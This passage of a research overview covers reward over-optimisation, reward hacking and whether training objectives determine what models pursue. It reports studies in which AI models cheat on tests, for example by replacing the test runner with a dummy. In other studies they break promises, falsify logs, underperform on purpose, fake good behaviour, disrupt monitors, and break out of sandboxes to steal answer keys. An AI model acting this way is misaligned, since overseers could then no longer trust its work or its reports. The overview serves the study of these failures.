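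As proxy size increased, β fell smoothly, so the gold score took longer to decline. Training on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 hardly beat chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

In this experiment, more labels could shrink the proxy's error because the gold model defined the correct score. With human labels, there is also a gap between what people choose and what they want. If raters prefer answers that only look correct, more choices from the same raters train the reward model to reproduce that mistake more accurately. Gao and colleagues call leaving out this gap the main limitation of their work. They also warn that their formulas might fail for more capable models, because the ones they tested were too weak to manipulate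 a proxy deliberately.

### What later work confirmed and changed

The same rise and fall appears in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula also fits the win rates of DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4 as the judge. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the evidence for the general shape is stronger than for the exact formula.

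Gao and colleagues found no simple rule linking the amount of preference data to the best distance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one by treating the task as picking the best of many random draws. The highest of N draws from a bell curve lies about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean. Picking the best of N answers produces a KL divergence of about log N, so limiting the divergence to K limits the gain to at most √(2K). But M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and the data contain no information about the others. The achievable gain therefore grows as the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller.

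The experiments tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, smaller proxies, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 95 to 99% of the variation in the peak gold reward. Growth in proportion to log M fitted almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy when the labels were noisy, so the evidence for very slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40%. The rule implies that ten times as much data raises the justified KL budget by only about 2.3. The experiments selected and reweighted sampled answers, so the rule still needs to be tested on policies during training.

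Gao and colleagues had also suspected that two reward models with equal accuracy on held-out comparisons would withstand optimisation equally well, and found weak support for this. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found cases where the more accurate model did worse. Its reward models were language models that judged which of two stories was better. Some gave only a verdict and learned by supervised fine-tuning, while others reasoned first and learned with GRPO. At every model size, the reasoning judges agreed more often with a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on a fixed test. But policies trained on the verdict-only judges' preferences reached higher peak ratings in seven of eight matched settings.

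With a judge and a policy of 4 billion parameters each, the policy trained by the reasoning judge reached a gold rating of 803 and then fell to 501. A reasoning judge with no special training led to a rating of 542 at the same step, and the verdict-only judge led to a peak of 961. The two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as format, so reasoning may not explain the gap. The gold judge was also a verdict-only model, which might bias the ratings towards similar judges, and a follow-up with a different reference judge was inconclusive. Larger judges helped, even when they were bigger than the policy, which agrees with the 2022 results.

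### Moloch's Bargain

A reward can also leave out something that matters. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models only on an audience's approval and measured how this affected the models' honesty. The title refers to Scott Alexander's 2014 essay about competition that pushes everyone to give up something they value.

El and Zou used two models with 8 billion parameters, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, to write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from political candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each item the model wrote two messages, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o mini said which they preferred and why. One training method fine-tuned the model on only the winning message, with the ordinary supervised loss. The other also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. The prompts told the models to stay truthful,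 but the training did not penalise false claims.

For each task, GPT-4o then checked messages written about 1,024 new items. The gains in the table are the percentage points by which the trained model's win rate against the untrained model exceeded 50%, and they stand for sales, votes and engagement. The rates are the shares of messages that contained misrepresentation (for sales) or disinformation (for the other two tasks).

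| Task | Model | Gain, winners only | Gain, winners and comments | Rate before | Rate after, winners only | Rate after, winners and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 6.26 | 5.93 | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 2.41 | 3.04 | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.16 | 4.87 | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
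| Social media | Qwen | 5.44 | 7.51 | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.82 | 2.43 | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

The clearest case is Qwen on social media, where disinformation nearly tripled as engagement rose. In one example, a news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post gave 80. Populist language in campaign statements also rose, from 26.7% to about 30% for Qwen and from 23.0% to between 24.5% and 25.0% for Llama. Posts that encouraged harmful behaviour became slightly more common but stayed below 2%.

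Other results are weaker than the relative figures suggest. Qwen's rate of misleading sales pitches rose by 57%, from 0.91% to 1.43%, but that is about 15 pitches in 1,024 instead of 9, and its sales hardly changed. The abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from Llama under different training methods. The method that increased sales by 6.3% increased misrepresentation by 5.7%, which is less than the variation between repeated runs of the checker. Disinformation in Llama's social media posts fell by 14.7% under one method and 28.9% under the other.

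The results also depended on the simulated audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with people described by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. Approval still rose, and so did misrepresentation and populism on average. Election disinformation did not change on average, and harmful encouragement fell slightly. Across both models, both methods and five kinds of harm, harm rose in 18 of 20 measurements with the first audience and 13 of 20 with the second.

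El and Zou say the effect might be smaller with real customers because they, unlike simulated customers, can buy a product and discover that the pitch was false. They showed people pairs of pitches from the trained and untrained Llama models, and people preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, compared with 55.9% for the simulated audience. The simulation therefore predicted people's preferences well in this one task, but the test does not show that false claims caused the preference, or what happens once buyers have been misled. The checker was also imperfect, agreeing with human labels on 88 of 100 sampled messages.

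### How often models cheat

Reward hacking means earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in how it is measured. For example, a model might write a program that passes the tests without solving the problem. Researchers can measure how often a model does this by setting tasks that have no honest solution, so that every apparent success is a hack.

Anthropic reported tests of this kind in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The rates below come from *Section 4a* and *Reward Hacking*, two parts of an outside summary of the card.

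| Impossible task | Model | Hack rate, ordinary prompt | Hack rate, prompt that forbids hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer's screen | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Using a computer's screen | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |

The newer model cheated less on both tasks, but without the warning it still cheated more than a third of the time on impossible coding problems. The older model cheated more on computer tasks with the warning than without it.

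Rates on ordinary work are far lower. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent in coding more often than GPT-5.5. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the highest rate of misbehaviour on real coding tasks from OpenAI's staff was 0.00251, or about one task in 400. On more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. These flags also cover taking forbidden actions and lying to users, so the rates are not directly comparable with Anthropic's. They miss any cheating that the monitors did not recognise.

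Cheating also makes the tests developers use to judge a model less reliable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recorded a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other publicly tested model it had evaluated. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR's estimate of how long a task the model can complete ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating. METR considered none of these figures reliable.

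### Limiting the distance

The KL penalty remained the most common safeguard in 2026, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Gao and colleagues found that it worked like early stopping. It made training settle sooner but did not raise the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy. They cautioned that this result might depend on their settings.

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tested the penalty on school maths problems. The reward came either from a fixed rule that checked the answer and its format, or from a language model acting as a judge. They also tested a second penalty, on the squared length of the gradient, which steers training away from narrow peaks in the reward. They argue that reward hacks often occur at such peaks, because a small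 change in the answer's formatting can win or lose a large reward. The table shows true accuracy on new problems.

| Training | Rule, 0.5-billion model | Rule, 1.5-billion model | Judge, 0.5-billion model | Judge, 1.5-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No limit | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient charge | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

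Without a limit, the larger model learned to fool the judge and lost nearly all its ability to answer correctly. The KL penalty prevented this, but with the rule, the small model lost 8 points because the penalty held it close to a poor starting point. The gradient charge did best in all four cases. But these models are small, and the supporting theory covers continuous actions, not text. The charge would fail against a flaw that earns equally high reward over a wide range of answers.

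Early stopping needs evidence of quality that the optimiser cannot influence. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the true reward may start to fall while the proxy is still rising, so stopping when the proxy levels off can be too late. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) stopped training when a detector found signs of reward hacking. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, this gave a higher win rate than a KL penalty, because the penalty also restricted useful changes.

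### Improving the reward

Averaging the scores of several reward models cancels errors that differ between them. Taking the lowest score is more cautious, since an answer scored 9, 4 and 3 then counts as 3 rather than 5.3. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, describes such groups of models as a practical way to allow for uncertainty. According to the title of earlier work cited by Aouad and colleagues, these groups "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking. A group cannot correct a mistake that all its models share, such as one in their common training data on preferences.

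*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) builds the caution into a single reward model. Policies trained with an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one. With the pessimistic model, the penalty was unnecessary and ruled out some good policies.

Developers can also collect new preferences on the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model, which supplies the kind of data the shop lacked. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that spreading the same distance over k rounds adds βd log k to the gold reward. If α and β stay the same, going from one round to two would therefore help as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), another survey, reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation, with diminishing gains.

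When a program can check the answer, a right-or-wrong reward is usually harder to exploit than partial credit. In *Physics-R1*, Yang (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems with each kind of reward. Partial credit added points for formatting, consistent units and similar features. The right-or-wrong reward did better on three of four tests, by up to 8.9 points, and tied on the fourth. When every answer in a group is wrong, partial credit still updates the model, pushing it towards the best-presented wrong answer.

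A checker can also accept wrong answers, and a KL penalty does not stop the policy from producing them. Suppose the reference model gives the right answer a probability of 30% and gives 6% to a wrong answer that the checker accepts. Both earn the same reward, so the best policy under the penalty multiplies both probabilities by the same factor and keeps their ratio at 5 to 1. As the penalty shrinks, the wrong answer's probability rises from 6% towards 17%.

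Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) showed in *Wrong the Same Way* that actual training can do better or worse than this, because all prompts share the same parameters. If the checker rejects a wrong answer on one prompt, the update that lowers its probability there also tends to lower it on other prompts. They trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems, with a checker that accepted one wrong answer to each. Before training, 12.8% of the accepted answers were wrong. When the checker accepted a different wrong answer for each problem, this share fell to 2.5%. When it accepted the same wrong answer for all 64, the share averaged 16.0%, and individual runs ranged from 2% to 56%. With a larger step size, the shared wrong answer became more common in all ten runs.

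This may explain why some studies find that reinforcement learning only inherits a model's cheating while others find that it makes cheating worse. It also affects how developers should audit a checker. Li and colleagues found that two repairs that removed the same number of errors could lead to true accuracies 38 points apart. They recommend looking first for mistakes that the checker accepts and the model already makes on many prompts. Their network had only about 100,000 parameters, so the size of the effect in a large model is unknown.

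Audits should cover the final test too. When Yang rescored the physics answers with a different language model as judge, some scores changed by up to 37 points, enough to reverse the ranking of some models. Every gain from training was still a gain under the new judge, so the choice of judge affected comparisons between models more than the conclusion that training had helped.

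## Does the objective settle what the trained model learns to pursue?

An objective scores a model only on the cases that arise in training. Large models have so many parameters that many different settings reach the same score, and these can behave differently on new cases. A model's behaviour on new cases therefore depends on the course of training as well as on the objective.

### Many solutions with the same loss

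Suppose a model predicts y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example has the inputs (1, 2) and the answer 5. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 bring the loss to zero, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2). But for the new inputs (2, 1), these three sets of weights predict 10, 7 and 4.

With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient is (w₁ + 2w₂ − 5) × (1, 2), so every step moves the weights along (1, 2). From (0, 0) with a step size of 0.1, they go to (0.5, 1), then (0.75, 1.5), and on towards (1, 2). This direction is at right angles to the line of perfect solutions, so the weights approach the point on that line closest to zero. Gradient descent therefore finds the solution with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights), although the loss contains no penalty on large weights. Researchers call a tendency like this implicit bias.

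A different starting point or update rule gives a different solution. Adam rescales each parameter's slope, so when both weights start at zero, it moves them by equal amounts.

| Method and starting weights | Final weights | Prediction for (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from (0, 0) | (1, 2) | 4 |
| Gradient descent from (3, 0) | (3.4, 0.8) | 7.6 |
| Adam from (0, 0) | (1.67, 1.67) | 5 |

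Each gradient is a combination of the training inputs, so gradient descent never changes the part of the weights at right angles to all of them. *Direction Matters* (2020) explains that both full-data and stochastic gradient descent therefore find the solution that fits the training data perfectly and is closest to the starting point. According to *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024), gradient descent reaches the solution with the smallest norm if the step size is below a limit set by the data and the weights start at zero or another combination of the inputs.

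The result carries over only partly to neural networks. Many networks use the ReLU operation, which replaces negative numbers with zero. An earlier counterexample with three data points showed that the smallest-norm rule can fail for these networks. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) measures how close training comes to the smallest norm when the data have many dimensions. It finds that the smallest-norm solution can depend on only some of the training examples, whereas in a linear model it depends on all of them.

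### What the step size rules out

In the two-point example y = wx, the slope of the loss changed by 2.5 for each unit of w, and training diverged above a step size of 0.8, which is 2/2.5. In a model with many parameters, the limit on the step size depends on the sharpness, which is the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. Gradient descent with step size η is stable near a solution only if the sharpness there is below 2/η.

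This limit on sharpness affects which solution training can settle on. The network y = abx, with input 1 and target 2, has zero loss whenever ab = 2, and the sharpness at such a point is a² + b². The sharpness is 4 at a = b = √2 and 16.25 at a = 4, b = 0.5. With a step size of 0.2 the limit is 10, so training can settle at the first solution but not the second.

If the weights start close to (4, 0.5), they bounce from one side of the solution to the other, and the bounces grow. Each step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²(ab − 2)², so the bouncing makes the two weights closer in size and lowers the sharpness. The bouncing dies away only once the sharpness is below 10. With very small steps, a² − b² would hardly change, and the weights would stay near (4, 0.5).

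Something similar happens in real networks, where the sharpness tends to rise during training. *Rod Flow* (2026) describes three phases. At first the sharpness is below 2/η and the loss falls steadily. When the sharpness reaches 2/η, the loss and gradient fluctuate violently. Training then enters a calmer phase, called the edge of stability, in which the sharpness stays near 2/η while the loss continues to fall.

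Several 2026 papers replace this jagged path with a smooth one that is easier to analyse. The "central flow" follows the loss downhill but keeps the sharpness from exceeding 2/η. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) derives this flow as a formal limit of gradient descent, in a setting where one part of the loss is much steeper than the rest. *Edge Flow* (2026) also tracks the size of the bounces, which lags behind the sharpness. This delay reproduces how the sharpness overshoots 2/η and then settles. On an image network trained with squared error, both flows closely matched the course of gradient descent.

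The step size affects which solutions training can reach as well as how fast it runs, since a larger step size excludes sharper solutions. The theory behind this mostly covers gradient descent on the full dataset. Language models are trained with noisy batches and other optimisers, so the theory applies to them only by analogy.

### Running right or finding the coin

Agents that earn equal scores can be pursuing different goals. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents on video games with randomly generated levels. In one game, the agent earned its reward by reaching a coin that, during training, was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right. It had kept its skill at the game but pursued the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

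If running right and seeking the coin both earn a reward of 1 on every training level, the gradient does not favour either. If the coin is elsewhere on 1% of levels, running right earns nothing on those but still averages 0.99. For a policy that seeks the coin with probability p and otherwise runs right, the gradient of expected reward with respect to the logit of p is only 0.01 × p(1 − p), so training may stop long before this gradient changes the policy much.

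More varied training levels helped in the 2021 study. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes changing the objective as well. An agent's regret on a level is the best possible reward there minus the reward it gets. An agent that runs right has an average regret of 0.01, but a regret of 1 on the levels with a moved coin. Minimising worst-case regret would therefore concentrate training on those levels. The paper proves that an agent with the wrong goal can approximately maximise average reward but cannot approximately minimise worst-case regret. In its grid-world experiments, regret-based methods were more robust, though they did not always find the best worst-case policy.

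*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a better model of its surroundings can help an agent plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

### Is reward the goal?

Reward enters the score-function estimator only as a number that multiplies a gradient. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues from this that reward strengthens whatever computations led to an action, but that this does not make reward the agent's aim. Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The computations behind that action concern rubbish and bins, so training strengthens those. If the robot later learns that the button causes the updates, nothing in its training has given it a motive to press the button.

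Turner uses the term "reward optimizer" only for an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects equally for everything that goes along with reward, such as rubbish ending up in bins when that is the task. Evolution selected for reproductive success, yet people care about many things other than their number of descendants.

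Some theorems guarantee that a learner will reach a reward-maximising policy, but they require it to explore all its options. A learner that never takes a rewarding action isn't reinforced for it, just as a person who never tries a drug doesn't become addicted to it, however rewarding the drug would be.

Turner's argument is weaker for language models. His robot starts with no concept of reward, but a language model has already been trained on text about graders and test suites when reinforcement learning begins. If it writes "the tests probably check this" and then earns a reward, the update strengthens that reasoning too. Turner's essay describes this route to reward-seeking but leaves open how pretraining affects his conclusion.

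In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues suggested that a trained model may itself be an optimiser with its own objective. If the training tasks vary enough, a general procedure that searches for good actions may be more compact than a separate habit for each task. Training evaluates only the model's behaviour, so the search could have any objective that produces good behaviour in training. In the worst case, a model with an unrelated long-term goal would perform well because it expected training to change it if it didn't. One reply is that a model need not have a single objective, since many context-dependent habits can also earn high rewards.

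*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats these views as different answers to one question, which is what motives produce behaviour that training reinforces. Three kinds could earn the maximum reward:

- wanting reward itself, or something very close to it
- wanting something later on, and treating good scores as a way to get it
- a patchwork of narrow motives that together cover the training tasks.

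A model that wants what the developers want earns less than the maximum reward if the grader makes mistakes. Suppose 5% of coding tasks have a faulty test. A model that writes what the user asked for earns 0.95 on average, and one that writes whatever passes earns 1. If the policy follows the second strategy with probability p, the gradient favours that strategy by 0.05 × p(1 − p), which is positive for any p strictly between 0 and 1. General motives also have an advantage over narrow ones when training introduces new kinds of task, because an agent that wants reward can work out what to do where existing habits don't apply.

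The same calculation shows why selection for reward-seeking may fail. At p = 0.01 the gradient is only 0.0005, and a strategy the model never tries gets no reinforcement. The essay itself predicts that current models will stay closer to their pretrained behaviour than to the behaviour that would maximise reward. If developers use only a few kinds of grader, a patchwork could also be enough to score well. Developers can also select against reward-seeking, for example by offering a high reward for something harmful and discarding the models that do it.

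### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

A model that pursues its grader's approval and one that pursues its user's approval behave identically when the grader and user prefer the same thing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated these aims by training two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred one coding style and users who preferred another, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The study measured reward-seeking by how much the two copies' code differed in line with the grader's described preferences.

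They tested the method on three models, trained to please the grader, the user and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, it identified the right target for each. They then applied it to saved copies of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a stage of reinforcement learning before any safety training. Later copies sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, while responses to conflicts between other parties changed comparatively little.

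A second experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Saved copy of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards completing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

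When the documents said that the grader rewarded completion, the late copy broke its promise about as often as it had before reading any documents. Both sets of documents made the early copy break its promise less often, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty in general, so the gap between the columns is more informative than either figure alone.

These results show that behaviour came to depend on beliefs about the grader, but Turner's definition requires more. A model might pursue a high score for its own sake, to avoid modification, or because it treats the grader as the best guide to what people want. Setting the grader against the user was meant to weaken that last explanation. Some transcripts come closer to Turner's definition. In one, which Højmark and colleagues picked by hand, the user asked for an odd number, a stray note in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even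 ones, and the model chose an even number.

### Reasoning about reward

Models also write about reward without being prompted to. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that this increased during the same stage of o3's training. It uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about grading or oversight that is not part of the task's scenario. In one form of metagaming, the model writes that it is probably in an alignment test. This rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples on alignment tests, although the training included no such tests. Longer reasoning does not explain the rise, because metagaming also increased in a setting where the length barely changed.

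More reasoning about reward did not always come with more bad behaviour. In many of the alignment tests, the rate of misaligned actions rose or stayed similarly high during training. In one, where the model could give a safety board a false copy of its survey answers, the rate fluctuated with no significant net change. Successful reward hacking in the training tasks remained very rare. Later training, including safety training, changed the figures unevenly between the late copy and the released o3.

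| Test | Metagaming, late copy | Metagaming, released model | Misaligned actions, late copy | Misaligned actions, released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs to avoid a penalty | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Deliberately underperforming on a quiz | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

The drop in the first row might mean that the model's motives improved, or only that it stopped writing them down. Evidence from inside the models helps distinguish these possibilities. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that an internal monitor detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even when neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, so the representation was contributing to its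 scores.

### After learning to cheat

A model that learns to cheat on flawed tests during training can also misbehave elsewhere. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported an example in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model knowledge of some reward hacks, through invented documents or instructions, and then trained it on real coding environments where those hacks could work. Once it had learned to hack, it also sabotaged work, cooperated with malicious users and faked good behaviour. Three measures reduced this wider misbehaviour: preventing the hacks, varied safety training, and "inoculation prompting", which tells the model during training that hacking is acceptable, so that hacking no longer involves disobedience.

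In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models of up to about 120 billion parameters. They found that the models usually learned to hack, but that wider misalignment was inconsistent. The table gives the two runs per model in which the model learned about the hacks only from documents.

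| Model | Average over six misalignment tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo, 7 billion, run 1 | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo, 7 billion, run 2 | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo, 32 billion, run 1 | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo, 32 billion, run 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

One test, on framing a colleague, accounts for most of the average in three of the four runs. In two of four models, training on the documents alone raised the misalignment score before any reinforcement learning. As a side effect of a KL penalty, some models learned to hack while their written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem.

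Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, left out the documents and let two large open models, GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5, discover the hacks themselves in a wider range of coding tasks. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so. One of its hacks replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. After training, both models also cheated more on new tasks, but their scores on the same six misalignment tests stayed near zero, apart from one test that Kimi K2.5 sometimes failed even before training. The models eventually disobeyed emphatic instructions never to hack, but this did not make them misaligned in other ways.

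Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a set of tricks and a mild tendency to use them. On unfamiliar tasks the models often tried one exploit and gave up, which would be unexpected if they had a strong general desire for reward. Documents about reward hacking might explain the difference from the other studies, by teaching a model to associate hacking with a bad character. The training may also have been too short, or too narrow, since nearly all of it involved software.

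In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus on 80 production environments that they knew to be hackable. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, and it gave advice on building biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader. The version from before this training never made unauthorised attacks. Where no grader was apparent, the trained model behaved well, and the researchers found no sign that it sought reward beyond the current task.

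This is the best evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model pursue reward, and tampering with the reward function fits Turner's stricter definition. But the researchers chose the environments because they were hackable, and the model's pursuit of reward depended on the setting, so ordinary alignment tests with no obvious grader would have missed it. The two Anthropic studies and the two on open models differ in model size, amount of training and prior knowledge of the hacks, so we cannot tell from them which of these factors determines how far cheating spreads.

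### Does a text predictor want to predict?

Turner's argument applies to losses as well as rewards, because a loss also only supplies updates to the model's parameters. A language model trained on cross-entropy has become good at predicting text, but this doesn't show that prediction is its aim.

A model that pursued low prediction error could achieve it by making text easier to predict, for example by writing the same word over and over or steering a conversation towards stock phrases. Training on a fixed body of text never reinforces this behaviour, because the model's outputs do not change which text comes next. Retraining on text that the model has influenced does not reinforce it either, just as the video service's retraining did not account for its own effect on viewers. Developers could accidentally select for this behaviour if they kept whichever model had the lowest error on conversations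 it had helped to write.

Training a model to predict text does not favour models that aim to predict well over models that simply predict. Both get the same loss on the training text, and reasoning about why to predict well uses computation that could go towards predicting the next token. A model could still form such an aim, since the loss does not rule it out, but few experiments have tested this.

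The document experiments do show that prediction training can change a model's behaviour in other ways. The two late copies of o3 in the promise test learned from invented documents with the same next-token loss, which had nothing to do with promises. They broke the promise at very different rates because their documents made different claims about what the grader rewarded.
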